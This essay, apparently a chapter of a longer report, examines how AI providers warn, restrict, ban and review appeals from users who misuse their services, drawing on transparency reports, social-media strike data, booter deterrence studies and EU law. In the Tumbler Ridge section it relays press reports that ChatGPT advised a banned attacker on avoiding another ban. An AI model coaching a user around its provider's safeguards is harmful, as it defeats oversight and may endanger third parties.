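The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on how they moderate content. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns the user that they could lose the account. If the user keeps misusing a service, OpenAI may disable that service, close the whole account, or both. Human reviewers typically confirm the individual violations that can lead to a closure. For egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, OpenAI can close an account even if the user has no earlier violations or warnings.

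OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* announces no change to this system, but it shows that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service. The suspension figures therefore combine people who lost access with people who only got a message. Anthropic publishes the number of bans but not warnings, which is unfortunate because the simplest check on a warning system is how many of the people it warns are later banned.

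OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page lists the severity of a violation and any earlier violations among the factors that decide a penalty, but it doesn't give a number of strikes. Publishing a number would let users know how many strikes they have left, but it would also let fraudsters know how many violations they can commit before being penalized.

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a useful step between a warning and termination. Users who repeatedly violate the company's policies keep their accounts but are temporarily subject to more sensitive filters, which the company removes after a period with few or no violations. However, more sensitive filters also flag more harmless questions. If those flags counted as new violations, a curious user might never return to the ordinary filter, so a provider should use the ordinary filter to decide whether the user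 has improved.

### Repeat violations at Facebook and YouTube

The best-known figures on warnings come from social media. Facebook used to quickly impose long penalties, such as a 30-day block on posting. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, had complained that such penalties could be disproportionate and opaque. In February 2023 Meta changed the system so that restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations (Bickert, 2023, *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*). Terrorism, child exploitation and other serious violations would still bring immediate penalties.

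Bickert, then Meta's head of content policy, reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes don't violate the rules again within 60 days. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reports that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never violate its policies again. Both figures come from the companies themselves, without control groups. To find out what a warning achieves, a company could remove the offending posts of all first-time violators but send an explanation to only a random half of them.

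Without that comparison, the warnings might account for most of the compliance or almost none of it. One of Bickert's examples is a person who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend to dinner. That person probably wouldn't break the same rule in the next 60 days even without a warning. Meta's figure also predates its reform, so it can't show that seven strikes work better than the old blocks. YouTube's figure predates the training course introduced in the same announcement.

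The companies can count only the violations they notice. Suppose someone breaks a rule four times in 60 days, and the company has a 10% chance of detecting each violation. The chance that it detects none of them is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about two-thirds of such people would appear to have reformed. The undercount may be worse for jailbreaks, because users who are warned learn which attempt the provider noticed.

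Even so, warnings take little effort and can help a provider tell users apart. In the earlier invented example, 8% of flagged users were malicious. Suppose a provider warns 1,000 flagged users, and 60% of the 80 malicious ones repeat the violation but only 15% of the 920 harmless ones do. The repeaters would then include 48 malicious users and 138 harmless ones, including the researcher. The share of malicious users would rise to about 26%, which is well below the 67% needed to justify a ban under the example's assumptions but high enough to justify a closer look.

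Two other YouTube rules would suit AI services. YouTube gives a separate warning for each policy, so unrelated mistakes don't immediately add up. The warning expires if the creator completes the training and then goes 90 days without violating the same policy. An AI provider could offer the teenager a short lesson on jailbreaks and bug bounties on similar terms. A fraudster would click through the lesson too, but would only get the first offense cleared.

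Meta also found that its 30-day blocks made patterns of violations harder to spot and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. This makes sense because a blocked user adds no posts that could reveal a pattern. A month-long suspension from an AI service would have the same drawback unless the provider investigated in the meantime.

### What deters people who buy attacks

Research on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, has better data and more independent authors. Booters charge perhaps $10 to $20 a month, and their customers are often young people who play computer games.

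*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) measured how the number of attacks changed after police acted against these services. The study used decoy servers that recorded attacks around the world, and modeled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the upward trend. The table shows the five periods in which attacks fell significantly below the model's prediction.

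| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
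| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The large Mirai figure may partly reflect other police action at about the same time, and the effect varied widely between countries. Collier and colleagues concluded that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect. Closing many sites at once worked better. The worldwide analysis had no control group, and the researchers looked for drops first and then matched them to events, which makes coincidental matches more likely. The researchers are suitably cautious about cause and effect.

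Collier and colleagues' most relevant finding for AI providers is that attacks stopped growing in the UK while warning advertisements ran there. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The advertisements told them that such attacks were illegal. The slope of the trend in attacks fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign in the UK, while it rose from 5.3 to 6.8 in the US. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly discouraged new customers by challenging the belief that booters were legal.

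Comparing Britain with the US helps, but it doesn't isolate the campaign's effect, because the vDOS sentencing came just before the campaign and police were also visiting suspected customers at home. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested the idea again with seven campaigns in six European countries, comparing each country with similar ones that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no significant effect, one in Portugal preceded a 36% fall, and one in the Netherlands preceded a 30% rise. One campaign ended early because Google suspended the Norwegian police's advertising account over an alleged policy violation.

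The British result is therefore promising but doesn't seem to hold reliably elsewhere. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that home visits may partly explain it. They also review experiments with warnings shown at the moment of misconduct, which is closer to what an AI provider can do. Banners on decoy computers didn't reduce the number of break-ins, though they seemed to shorten them. Critics point out that some of the intruders may have been automated programs. In another experiment, some warning messages halved visits to a website offering barely legal pornography.

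A provider can show a warning seconds after a user pastes in a jailbreak, whereas police advertisements reach many people who will never commit a crime. The research on booters suggests the message should correct a mistaken belief, such as "everyone does this and the company doesn't mind", rather than just threaten the user. The research gives little reason to expect that a warning will deter a fraudster, who already knows fraud is illegal.

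### Where banned users go

Anthropic forbids people to get around a ban by creating a new account, using another of their own or borrowing someone else's. A parent who lets a banned teenager use the family account also breaks this rule. A provider can check for links between accounts, but the people it most wants to exclude are often the ones who work hardest to avoid such links. The operator in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, and the seller of covert access for virologists came back within days.

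A ban can still reduce misuse if returning is a nuisance. In the largest campaign against booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, police seized about 60 domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that more than half the sites in the first wave came back, typically within about 20 hours, and every site in the second wave returned. Visits to the replacement sites were 80% to 90% lower than visits to the originals. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave but recovered in about six weeks, and the second wave had almost no measurable effect on them, so some customers evidently went elsewhere.

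When PayPal stopped handling payments for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, only 11% of customers who had used it to pay one booter, vDOS, switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Small obstacles seem to put off many casual customers. This reduces harm when casual customers cause much of it, as they do with booters. Casual users of an AI service are mostly harmless, so a ban that is easy to evade may drive curious teenagers away permanently but stop fraudsters only briefly.

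Some users have also found a way to avoid bans. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, that after restrictions like the one on the developer who worked on Samsung televisions, people who use AI to take apart their own devices were moving to alternatives where nobody could disable their accounts. Koebler expects the hobby's future to lie in open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers.

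The article gives no numbers, and Koebler openly sympathizes with the hobbyists, so it doesn't establish how many have moved. The original provider can't warn someone who runs a downloaded model at home, or see whether that person has moved on from their own televisions to other people's. If the downloaded model is weaker, a ban still limits what an attacker can do. Banning a harmless user makes nobody safer, and the provider loses a customer and useful information about how people get past its safeguards.

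### The Tumbler Ridge attacker

In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had reportedly banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) relays a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the advice as "Just be clever about it." If these reports are accurate, the attacker had regained access after the first ban, presumably through a second account.

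These details should be read with some caution. The Canadian Press notes in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) that the magazine article doesn't describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that in late September the journalist was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

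The province has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the attacker's conversations but failed to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. OpenAI's standard for contacting police is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Under this standard, the provider has a reason to wait when a person has a credible plan for an attack that is still months away, even though the provider may never see that person's conversations again once it has closed the account.

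A ban on its own is a poor response to a possible shooter. It protects the service from misuse but leaves the intended victims no safer, and it may cut off the provider's only source of information about the danger. A provider that closes an account over threats of violence should therefore decide at the same time whether anyone else needs to know, and watch for the same person returning. If it finds a second account, it should read the old and new conversations together. The return shows that the ban hasn't worked, though it doesn't prove that the person has a plan.

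One terrible case doesn't justify reporting everyone a provider bans for violent content, because we can't tell from it how many people wrote similar things and hurt nobody. Careless reporting can also get people arrested for joking, as happened to schoolchildren in Tennessee and Florida. A better rule might drop the requirement that a threat be imminent when a trained reviewer finds a credible plan, a named target and some sign of preparation. In less certain cases, a provider could ask threat assessment specialists for advice before giving the police a name.

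Public figures don't yet help much in judging what leads OpenAI to report a user to the authorities. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 10 emergency requests for user data from governments and police and disclosed data in response to one. The authorities asked first in all of these cases, so the figures don't show how often OpenAI contacted them on its own initiative.

### How much a penalty should take away

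Penalties vary in how long they last and how much of a person's life they affect. In November 2026 a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding app. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that millions of people saw the post and that some developers decided not to use Gemini with their main accounts because they feared losing their email and photos too.

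Google restored the account within a day. In a statement on November 30, it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI use. The company's automated defenses against account hijacking had wrongly triggered the suspension. Google added that when people break the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service.

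This policy is sensible because a jailbreak sent to Gemini doesn't justify taking away someone's family photographs, and a person who fears losing them may avoid even legitimate tests. But the promise covers only penalties for misusing the AI services. As Sharma points out, a mistake by Google's other systems can still lock somebody out of everything, and most people can't rely on a viral post to get their access restored faster.

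A restriction can also affect too many people when several share an account. Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organization because of unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing, although they can ask for a review. It does let people with banned consumer accounts log in to delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data. This is a small burden for the company, and it means a mistaken ban needn't destroy months of someone's work.

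| Penalty | What the user loses | How long it lasts | Can the provider undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing immediately, but it may count as a strike | Until the strike expires, if it ever does | Yes, by deleting the strike |
| Stricter filters | Some answers, including harmless ones | Ideally until the user's record improves | Yes |
| Loss of one service | One tool, such as a coding agent | Anything from days to permanently | Mostly, though the user may have missed a deadline |
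| Suspension | The whole account | Until a review ends or a set time passes | Mostly, with the same problem |
| Ban | The account and perhaps any others the user has | Permanently, unless the provider reverses it | Partly, if the user hasn't given up or lost data |
| Police report | Privacy, and possibly liberty | Outside the provider's control | No |

The table suggests that a penalty should be no broader than the evidence supports. If the hobbyist keeps using jailbreaks on questions about televisions, the provider could restrict help with security work and still let them write letters and plan holidays. A ban makes more sense for a proven fraudster, because a narrow limit would still allow ordinary writing help, which is the most useful tool for fraud.

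The length of a restriction also affects how users respond. A short restriction with a clear end gives them a reason to stay and behave, but a user who is banned permanently has nothing to lose by opening another account. A provider could review bans for minor violations after a year, but not bans for extorting a company.

### When to skip the warning

Meta, OpenAI and YouTube can all close an account without warning for a severe violation. This is easy to defend when the user uploads child sexual abuse material or is in the middle of attacking a named company. They would learn nothing new from a warning, and could use the extra time to do irreversible damage to someone else. The same applies to a person who returns after a ban for serious misuse and resumes the same project.

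A provider should ban a user without a warning only if it has strong evidence about what the user is doing and waiting would be dangerous. Even then, it can often suspend the account first and make the ban permanent after a person has reviewed the case. A serious subject alone isn't enough, because blocking the answer already prevents most of the harm. A jailbreak with no sign of a victim or a wider plan meets neither condition, so the teenager and the hobbyist should get a warning.

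### Limits that the user doesn't know about

Providers can also restrict people without telling them, by slowing their access, tightening filters or giving them weaker answers. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of a penalty and its reasons, but doesn't commit to doing so. Anthropic describes its stricter filters without promising that users will know when it has applied them.

Secrecy has an advantage against skilled attackers, who can open a new account or change their methods once they learn that the provider has noticed them. If they suspect nothing, they may keep revealing accomplices and targets. Police used a related tactic against booters by setting up fake ones that accepted registrations and then warned the people who had signed up. Interest in these sites faded within days, but the Cambridge researchers think the sites helped to undermine trust in the market.

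People eventually learned what was going on with that tactic, but with a permanent silent limit they never do. The teenager can't learn a rule from it, and the hobbyist can't object to a penalty they don't know exists. It would also spoil the researcher's study, because the researcher might report a restricted account's refusals as the model's normal behavior. Secretly weakening answers is the hardest to defend, because a nurse could rely on a poor answer about a drug, believing it was the best the model could give.

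Limiting an account without telling the user seems justifiable for a few days during an investigation of serious harm, if a named staff member approves the limit and it has a fixed end date. In other cases, the provider can tell the user that the account is restricted, for how long and under which rule, without revealing the technical signals behind the decision. A fraudster would learn a little from this notice, but would probably have noticed the extra refusals anyway.

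## How often are bans wrong?

Users who know they have been banned can appeal, and the results of those appeals are the main public evidence on how often AI providers ban the wrong people. Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. They show that the company has restored tens of thousands of banned accounts, but they don't give an error rate.

### Four half-years of bans at Anthropic

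Anthropic reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last three columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
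| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but overturns rose about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded went from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or become more willing to give people a second chance. One faulty batch of bans could also account for most of the increase. At the old rate of 3.3%, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans, so a batch that led to 29,000 successful appeals would explain the remaining overturns.

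The mix of bans may have changed too. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) named only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The company either began counting more kinds of bans or described the same ones more fully, so comparisons across that change are unreliable. The description then stayed the same, so the change in description can't explain the rise to 11.4 million.

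Anthropic doesn't break down its total number of bans by reason. The total includes bans for misuse and for logins from unsupported countries, and it may also include bans for fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Nobody outside the company can tell whether bans for jailbreaking number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

OpenAI reportedly suspended many users on November 8, 2026, seemingly for varied reasons. According to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the affected users had often resold API credit, shared subscriptions, bought accounts in low-price countries or passed Codex access on to other people. But some said they had done none of this, and had perhaps only used the free version to read academic papers. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that some users thought OpenAI had wrongly linked them to accounts it had already banned.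 All of this comes from the users themselves. OpenAI's support team replied that it couldn't handle individual appeals in a public forum, and didn't explain the suspensions.

Even a separate count of bans for "malicious use" might not help much, because the term can cover overloading a service, which is very different from trying to hurt or rob someone. 第一财经 also relays reports that Google banned hundreds of paying subscribers for using a third-party tool called OpenClaw, saying their "malicious use" had made the service worse for others.

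### Between 42,000 and 1.2 million

There are two tempting ways to turn Anthropic's latest figures into an error rate. The first divides overturned bans by all bans, which gives about 0.4%. The second assumes that every ban was as likely to be wrong as the ones people appealed:

42,000 / 398,000 × 11.4 million ≈ 1.2 million wrong bans

The first method counts everyone who didn't appeal as rightly banned, but some harmless people surely never appeal, such as an embarrassed teenager or a hobbyist who finds it easier to sign up with another company. The method also assumes that Anthropic was right every time it refused an appeal.

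The second method assumes that people who appeal are typical of everyone Anthropic bans, which is unlikely. A nurse who has lost months of work has much more reason to appeal than someone who would have to write a separate appeal for each of 5,000 fake accounts.

Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were on fake accounts, all of them correct and none appealed. The other 1.4 million were on ordinary users, 28% of whom appealed. If those who appealed were typical of this group, about 148,000 bans were wrong. That is 1.3% of all bans, but more than 10% of the bans on ordinary users. The provider could truthfully advertise the first percentage, but the second is more relevant to someone who has lost an account.

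The true number could lie outside the range. If reviewers restored the accounts of many fraudsters who made convincing appeals, fewer than 42,000 bans might have been wrong. If they rejected most honest appeals, the number could be above 1.2 million. Some appeals and overturns may also concern bans from an earlier half-year, though this should matter less than the other problems.

It is also unclear what should count as a wrong ban. Appeal reviewers presumably check whether the user broke the company's rules. The researcher who tested jailbreaks without permission did break them, so rejecting an appeal would be correct by that standard. But the researcher meant no harm, so the ban is still a false positive when judged by intent. A provider that applied its rules perfectly could therefore overturn almost no bans and still ban many harmless people.

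### What other companies publish

OpenAI discloses less about bans than Anthropic does. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives exact counts of the child-safety reports OpenAI made in the first half of 2026 (126,597) and the government requests it received, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals.

OpenAI publishes tables on its moderation in the EU, including user complaints, but several features described in the cover letter to its 2025 filing make them a poor guide to wrongful bans. The tables cover only users in the EU. The services listed are ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora; Codex isn't listed. One piece of content can also produce several recorded actions, such as removing a shared link and closing the account. Since the tables count warnings as suspensions too, dividing successful complaints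 by recorded suspensions wouldn't give the share of bans that were mistakes.

The EU's reporting rules cover the accuracy and possible error rate of companies' automated moderation. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI said that internal experts regularly check the work of the people who review violations, and that a new version of its moderation model had scored 42% better on an internal test. Both are reassuring, but neither shows how many closed accounts should have stayed open. A company can still ban people for the wrong reasons even if its model gets much better at labeling text and images.

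Other companies' EU reports help even less. Anthropic covers only some features of Claude.ai and says the official templates don't always suit such a service. Google reported on Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube for the first half of 2025, but not on Gemini. Microsoft describes action against accounts on its search engine, Bing, from which we can learn little about people who jailbreak a chatbot. The EU's rules evidently suit services that show content to the public better than they suit private conversations with a model.

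The same rules have produced much better figures for social media. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems. This is almost three times Anthropic's latest overturn rate, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. The 165 million include decisions about single posts as well as accounts, and a second reviewer can usually judge a post more easily than a person's intentions. A low overturn rate can also mean that reviewers are unwilling to admit mistakes.

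Outside reviewers seem to disagree with platforms more often. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies considered more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the ones they closed. People who take a complaint that far probably have stronger cases than most. The rate also depends on how reviewers handle cases where the platform doesn't send them the content. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* describes one of these bodies, which ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions. In some of those cases, it ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content for review.

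### Banned for taking apart a television

The developer who lost access to OpenAI after working on Samsung televisions is a security researcher who posts on X as log4j. The fullest account of the case is *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), by 新智元, another Chinese technology outlet. In October 2026, log4j published details of how they had taken apart the software on their own 2025 Samsung television. Two days later, on October 23, OpenAI closed their account for "cyber abuse", and they lost about $500 in credit. They insisted that they had never used OpenAI's services to build tools for attacking anyone.

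Three days after the ban, the programmer Eric S. Raymond publicly attacked AI companies' safety policies. An OpenAI employee, whom Koebler identifies as the engineer Tarun Gogineni, replied, blaming such restrictions on "difficult decision boundaries" and saying that a fix was on the way. A decision boundary is the line between what a classifier flags and what it lets through, and dual-use work like this falls close to it.

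On November 3, eleven days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. 机器之心 also reports the apology, but the evidence still appears to be log4j's screenshot, not a public statement from OpenAI. The apology is believable because Gogineni had already said such blocks were mostly accidental, and log4j had little to gain by inventing an apology from a company they had been complaining about. 新智元 goes too far in treating the email as official approval for any reverse engineering that isn't a malicious attack, since by the outlet's own account the email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

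The mistake probably wasn't the only one. Koebler reports that other people received warnings or restrictions after asking Codex to take apart hardware or even their own code. Classifier errors tend to cluster because a badly placed boundary affects everyone doing the same unusual but harmless work. The average error rate for all bans can therefore be low even when the rate among people who repair old devices is very high.

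It is also unclear how much the publicity helped. Someone with an audience on X got an apology after 11 days, and Google restored a developer's account within a day once millions of people had seen the complaint. A hobbyist with 30 followers may wait much longer. A provider could find out by comparing how quickly it corrects the same kind of mistake for users who attract attention and users who don't.

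### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

Some wrongful bans have nothing to do with what the user asked. In June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It didn't give the cause or the number of people affected.

Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of OpenAI's updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC on June 5. Just under two hours later, it announced that it had suspended accounts by mistake and was restoring them. At 16:09 it declared that all services had recovered. At 20:53 it said everyone affected should have received an email, but 26 minutes later it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning.

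The incident therefore lasted 16 hours and 50 minutes by Pingoru's count. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the same updates but gives the duration as 2 hours and 42 minutes, because it counts only up to the first announcement of a recovery. The longer figure is more accurate for anyone whose suspension OpenAI discovered only that evening.

Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, claims never to have got a banned account back. Madbaron describes appealing straight away and receiving a refusal that seemed automatic. OpenAI then restored the accounts of people who hadn't appealed, according to Madbaron, but support staff said they couldn't override a final decision. A member of the forum's support team replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists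 had reviewed the case by hand.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, although the dates slightly favor OpenAI. Madbaron remembered the bans as happening "probably on Thursday", and June 5 was a Friday. But the fault might have begun before OpenAI started to investigate it. The support team's reply also misdates the mass suspension to July 5, a month later than the date in both copies of the status updates.

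The Madbaron incident, whoever is right about it, shows how appeal statistics can miss wrongful bans. If a company refuses an appeal before it discovers a fault, the refusal makes the ban look correct. If it then restores thousands of accounts at once, those whose owners never appealed may not be counted as overturned, so the overturn rate might hardly change even though the company has corrected a huge mistake.

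### What a random audit would add

To estimate how many bans are wrong, a provider has to include bans that nobody complained about. It could pick 1,000 bans at random and give each one to two reviewers who work separately and read the evidence before learning why the account was closed. If they judged 50 of the bans to be mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably be between 3.7% and 6.5%. At 20 minutes per review, the work would add up to about four months for one full-time employee, which is a small expense for a company that closes millions of accounts.

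A sample from all bans would probably include too few jailbreakers. If they made up 1% of bans, only about 10 of the 1,000 cases would be theirs. The provider should take a separate sample for each reason, such as 1,000 bans for jailbreaking and 1,000 for cyber abuse. It would also need to publish how many bans it made for each reason, which would be useful even without the audit.

The reviewers should record separately whether the user did what the provider thought, whether this broke a rule, and whether there was good evidence that the user intended harm. In log4j's case, the provider was right that the user had reverse engineered a television but wrong to treat this as abuse. In the teenager's case, the user did break a rule, but nothing suggested a harmful plan. With the invented figures used earlier, a ban made sense only if the user was at least 67% likely to be malicious. If the audit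 found good evidence of malice in only 40% of the bans for jailbreaking, the provider should give many of those users a warning or a limit instead.

Reviewers would still disagree about some people's intentions, as Berlin and Swanda's raters did, so they need to be able to answer "can't tell". Suppose 600 of 1,000 bans were clearly right, 100 were clearly wrong and 300 remained uncertain. The error rate would be between 10% and 40%. The provider could narrow this range by inviting some of the users in the uncertain cases to explain themselves, and might learn from their answers which kinds of evidence lead to classifier errors.

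Employees may be reluctant to find that their colleagues were wrong, so an outside auditor should check at least part of the sample. This would reduce the privacy of people who never asked for a review, because the auditor would read their conversations. To limit this, the provider could remove names and show only the conversations that led to the ban, plus any others the auditor needs to understand them.

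To find the attackers it has missed, a provider would need a different sample. With a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 open accounts would contain about one malicious user, whom the reviewers might easily overlook. Sampling accounts that a classifier flagged but a person left open would be more efficient, but would still miss anyone careful enough never to set off the classifier.

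## What does a fair appeal need?

An audit can estimate how many bans are wrong, but it doesn't help someone who has just lost an account they need for work. That person has to find out what the provider thinks they did, then persuade someone there to review the decision.

### Appealing to Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept appeals from banned users but leave a lot unspecified. The table compares what Anthropic tells these users with what OpenAI tells them on its help page and in its policy on *Transparency & content moderation*.

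| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the ban | Lists general grounds, such as repeated violations or an unsupported location | "May" send details and reasons |
| How to appeal | A form that users can open only after logging in to the banned account | A link in the notice, or a web form if the user can't get at the email |
| What to send | The completed form | User ID, organization ID and any relevant context |
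| Who reviews | The Safeguards team | Not specified |
| Deadline for a decision | None, and replies are currently slower than usual | None |
| Access to data meanwhile | Users can export it, but the type of violation may restrict what they get | Not specified |

Anthropic's login requirement confirms that the person appealing controls the account, though it could shut out someone whose account was stolen. The export helps with the appeal because old conversations are often the best evidence of what a project was about. Anthropic has good reason to withhold a file of weapons instructions, but if it withholds too much, the users it accuses of the most serious violations will have the least evidence for their defense.

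OpenAI's deactivation notices can be vague. One user posted theirs in *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a thread on the company's forum. The notice referred to "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies" and named no rule, conversation or date. The user had been trying to complete an identity check when the page crashed, and could only guess that the ban was a technical error.

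Rejected appeals can be just as hard to understand. A user in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* reports that OpenAI upheld a ban, declined to give specific reasons and ruled out further appeals. In another thread with the same title, a user quotes a reply in which OpenAI upheld "a warning", although it had closed the account. According to the user, OpenAI had earlier called the closure an error. A fraudster could write posts like these, so they don't show that the bans were wrong. Still, in the second case, a reviewer who checked the account's record should have noticed that the penalty was a ban, not a warning.

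OpenAI promises to reverse the penalty if an appeal succeeds. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting "manifestly unfounded" notices. A nervous user might conclude that appealing is risky, so OpenAI could make clear that it won't penalize anyone for one honest appeal that fails.

### What EU law requires

Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act build up in tiers, as Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* explains. Online platforms, which store users' information and show it to the public, have more duties than hosting services that only store it. Four articles of the law matter most for appeals.

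| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision | Hosting services |
| 20 | A free complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision, in which qualified staff supervise decisions and automated tools don't decide alone | Online platforms |
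| 21 | Cooperation with certified outside bodies, whose rulings are not binding | Online platforms |
| 23 | Temporary suspension, after a warning, of users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and a similar pause on complaints from people who frequently file baseless ones | Online platforms |

Chatbots don't fit these categories neatly. A provider that stores conversations is arguably a hosting service and so must give banned users reasons for the ban. But private conversations don't reach the public, so a user banned over a private conversation may have no right to the complaint system or the outside body. A user banned over a custom chatbot they published in OpenAI's catalog would have a stronger claim.

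Article 23 also gives jailbreakers limited protection. It requires platforms to warn users before suspending them for manifestly illegal content, but a jailbreak usually breaks only the company's own terms. The article does require platforms to consider the user's intention, though sensibly only "where it is possible to identify it".

OpenAI's EU reports include ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, and the company accepts that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it doesn't specify which. Anthropic treats only "some aspects" of Claude.ai as covered. Fines for services the law covers can reach 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

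ChatGPT now faces stricter rules, though they will do little to help someone whose account is banned. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Anthropic put its own total "well below" the threshold for the six months to October 2025.

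OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for outside researchers, but not a hearing for individual users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. They think it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Researchers might still be able to use their new access to study wrongful bans, since the risks OpenAI must assess include harm to fundamental rights.

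### What outside reviewers decided

The best evidence on independent appeals comes from social media. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under Article 21, hears complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not about ChatGPT or Claude. Its *Transparency Report* covers 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Type of ruling | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
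|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 | 72% |

When the reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including default rulings would raise the figure to 88%, but it would then mostly measure how often platforms failed to cooperate.

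The results for suspended accounts are more limited. More than 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, but the reviewers received the relevant content for fewer than 150 and overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. The reviewers ask only for the last item that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms replied that they couldn't find it, and some sent the text of the user's profile instead. A default ruling is a poor result for a suspended user, because nobody has examined the case and the platform doesn't have to restore the account.

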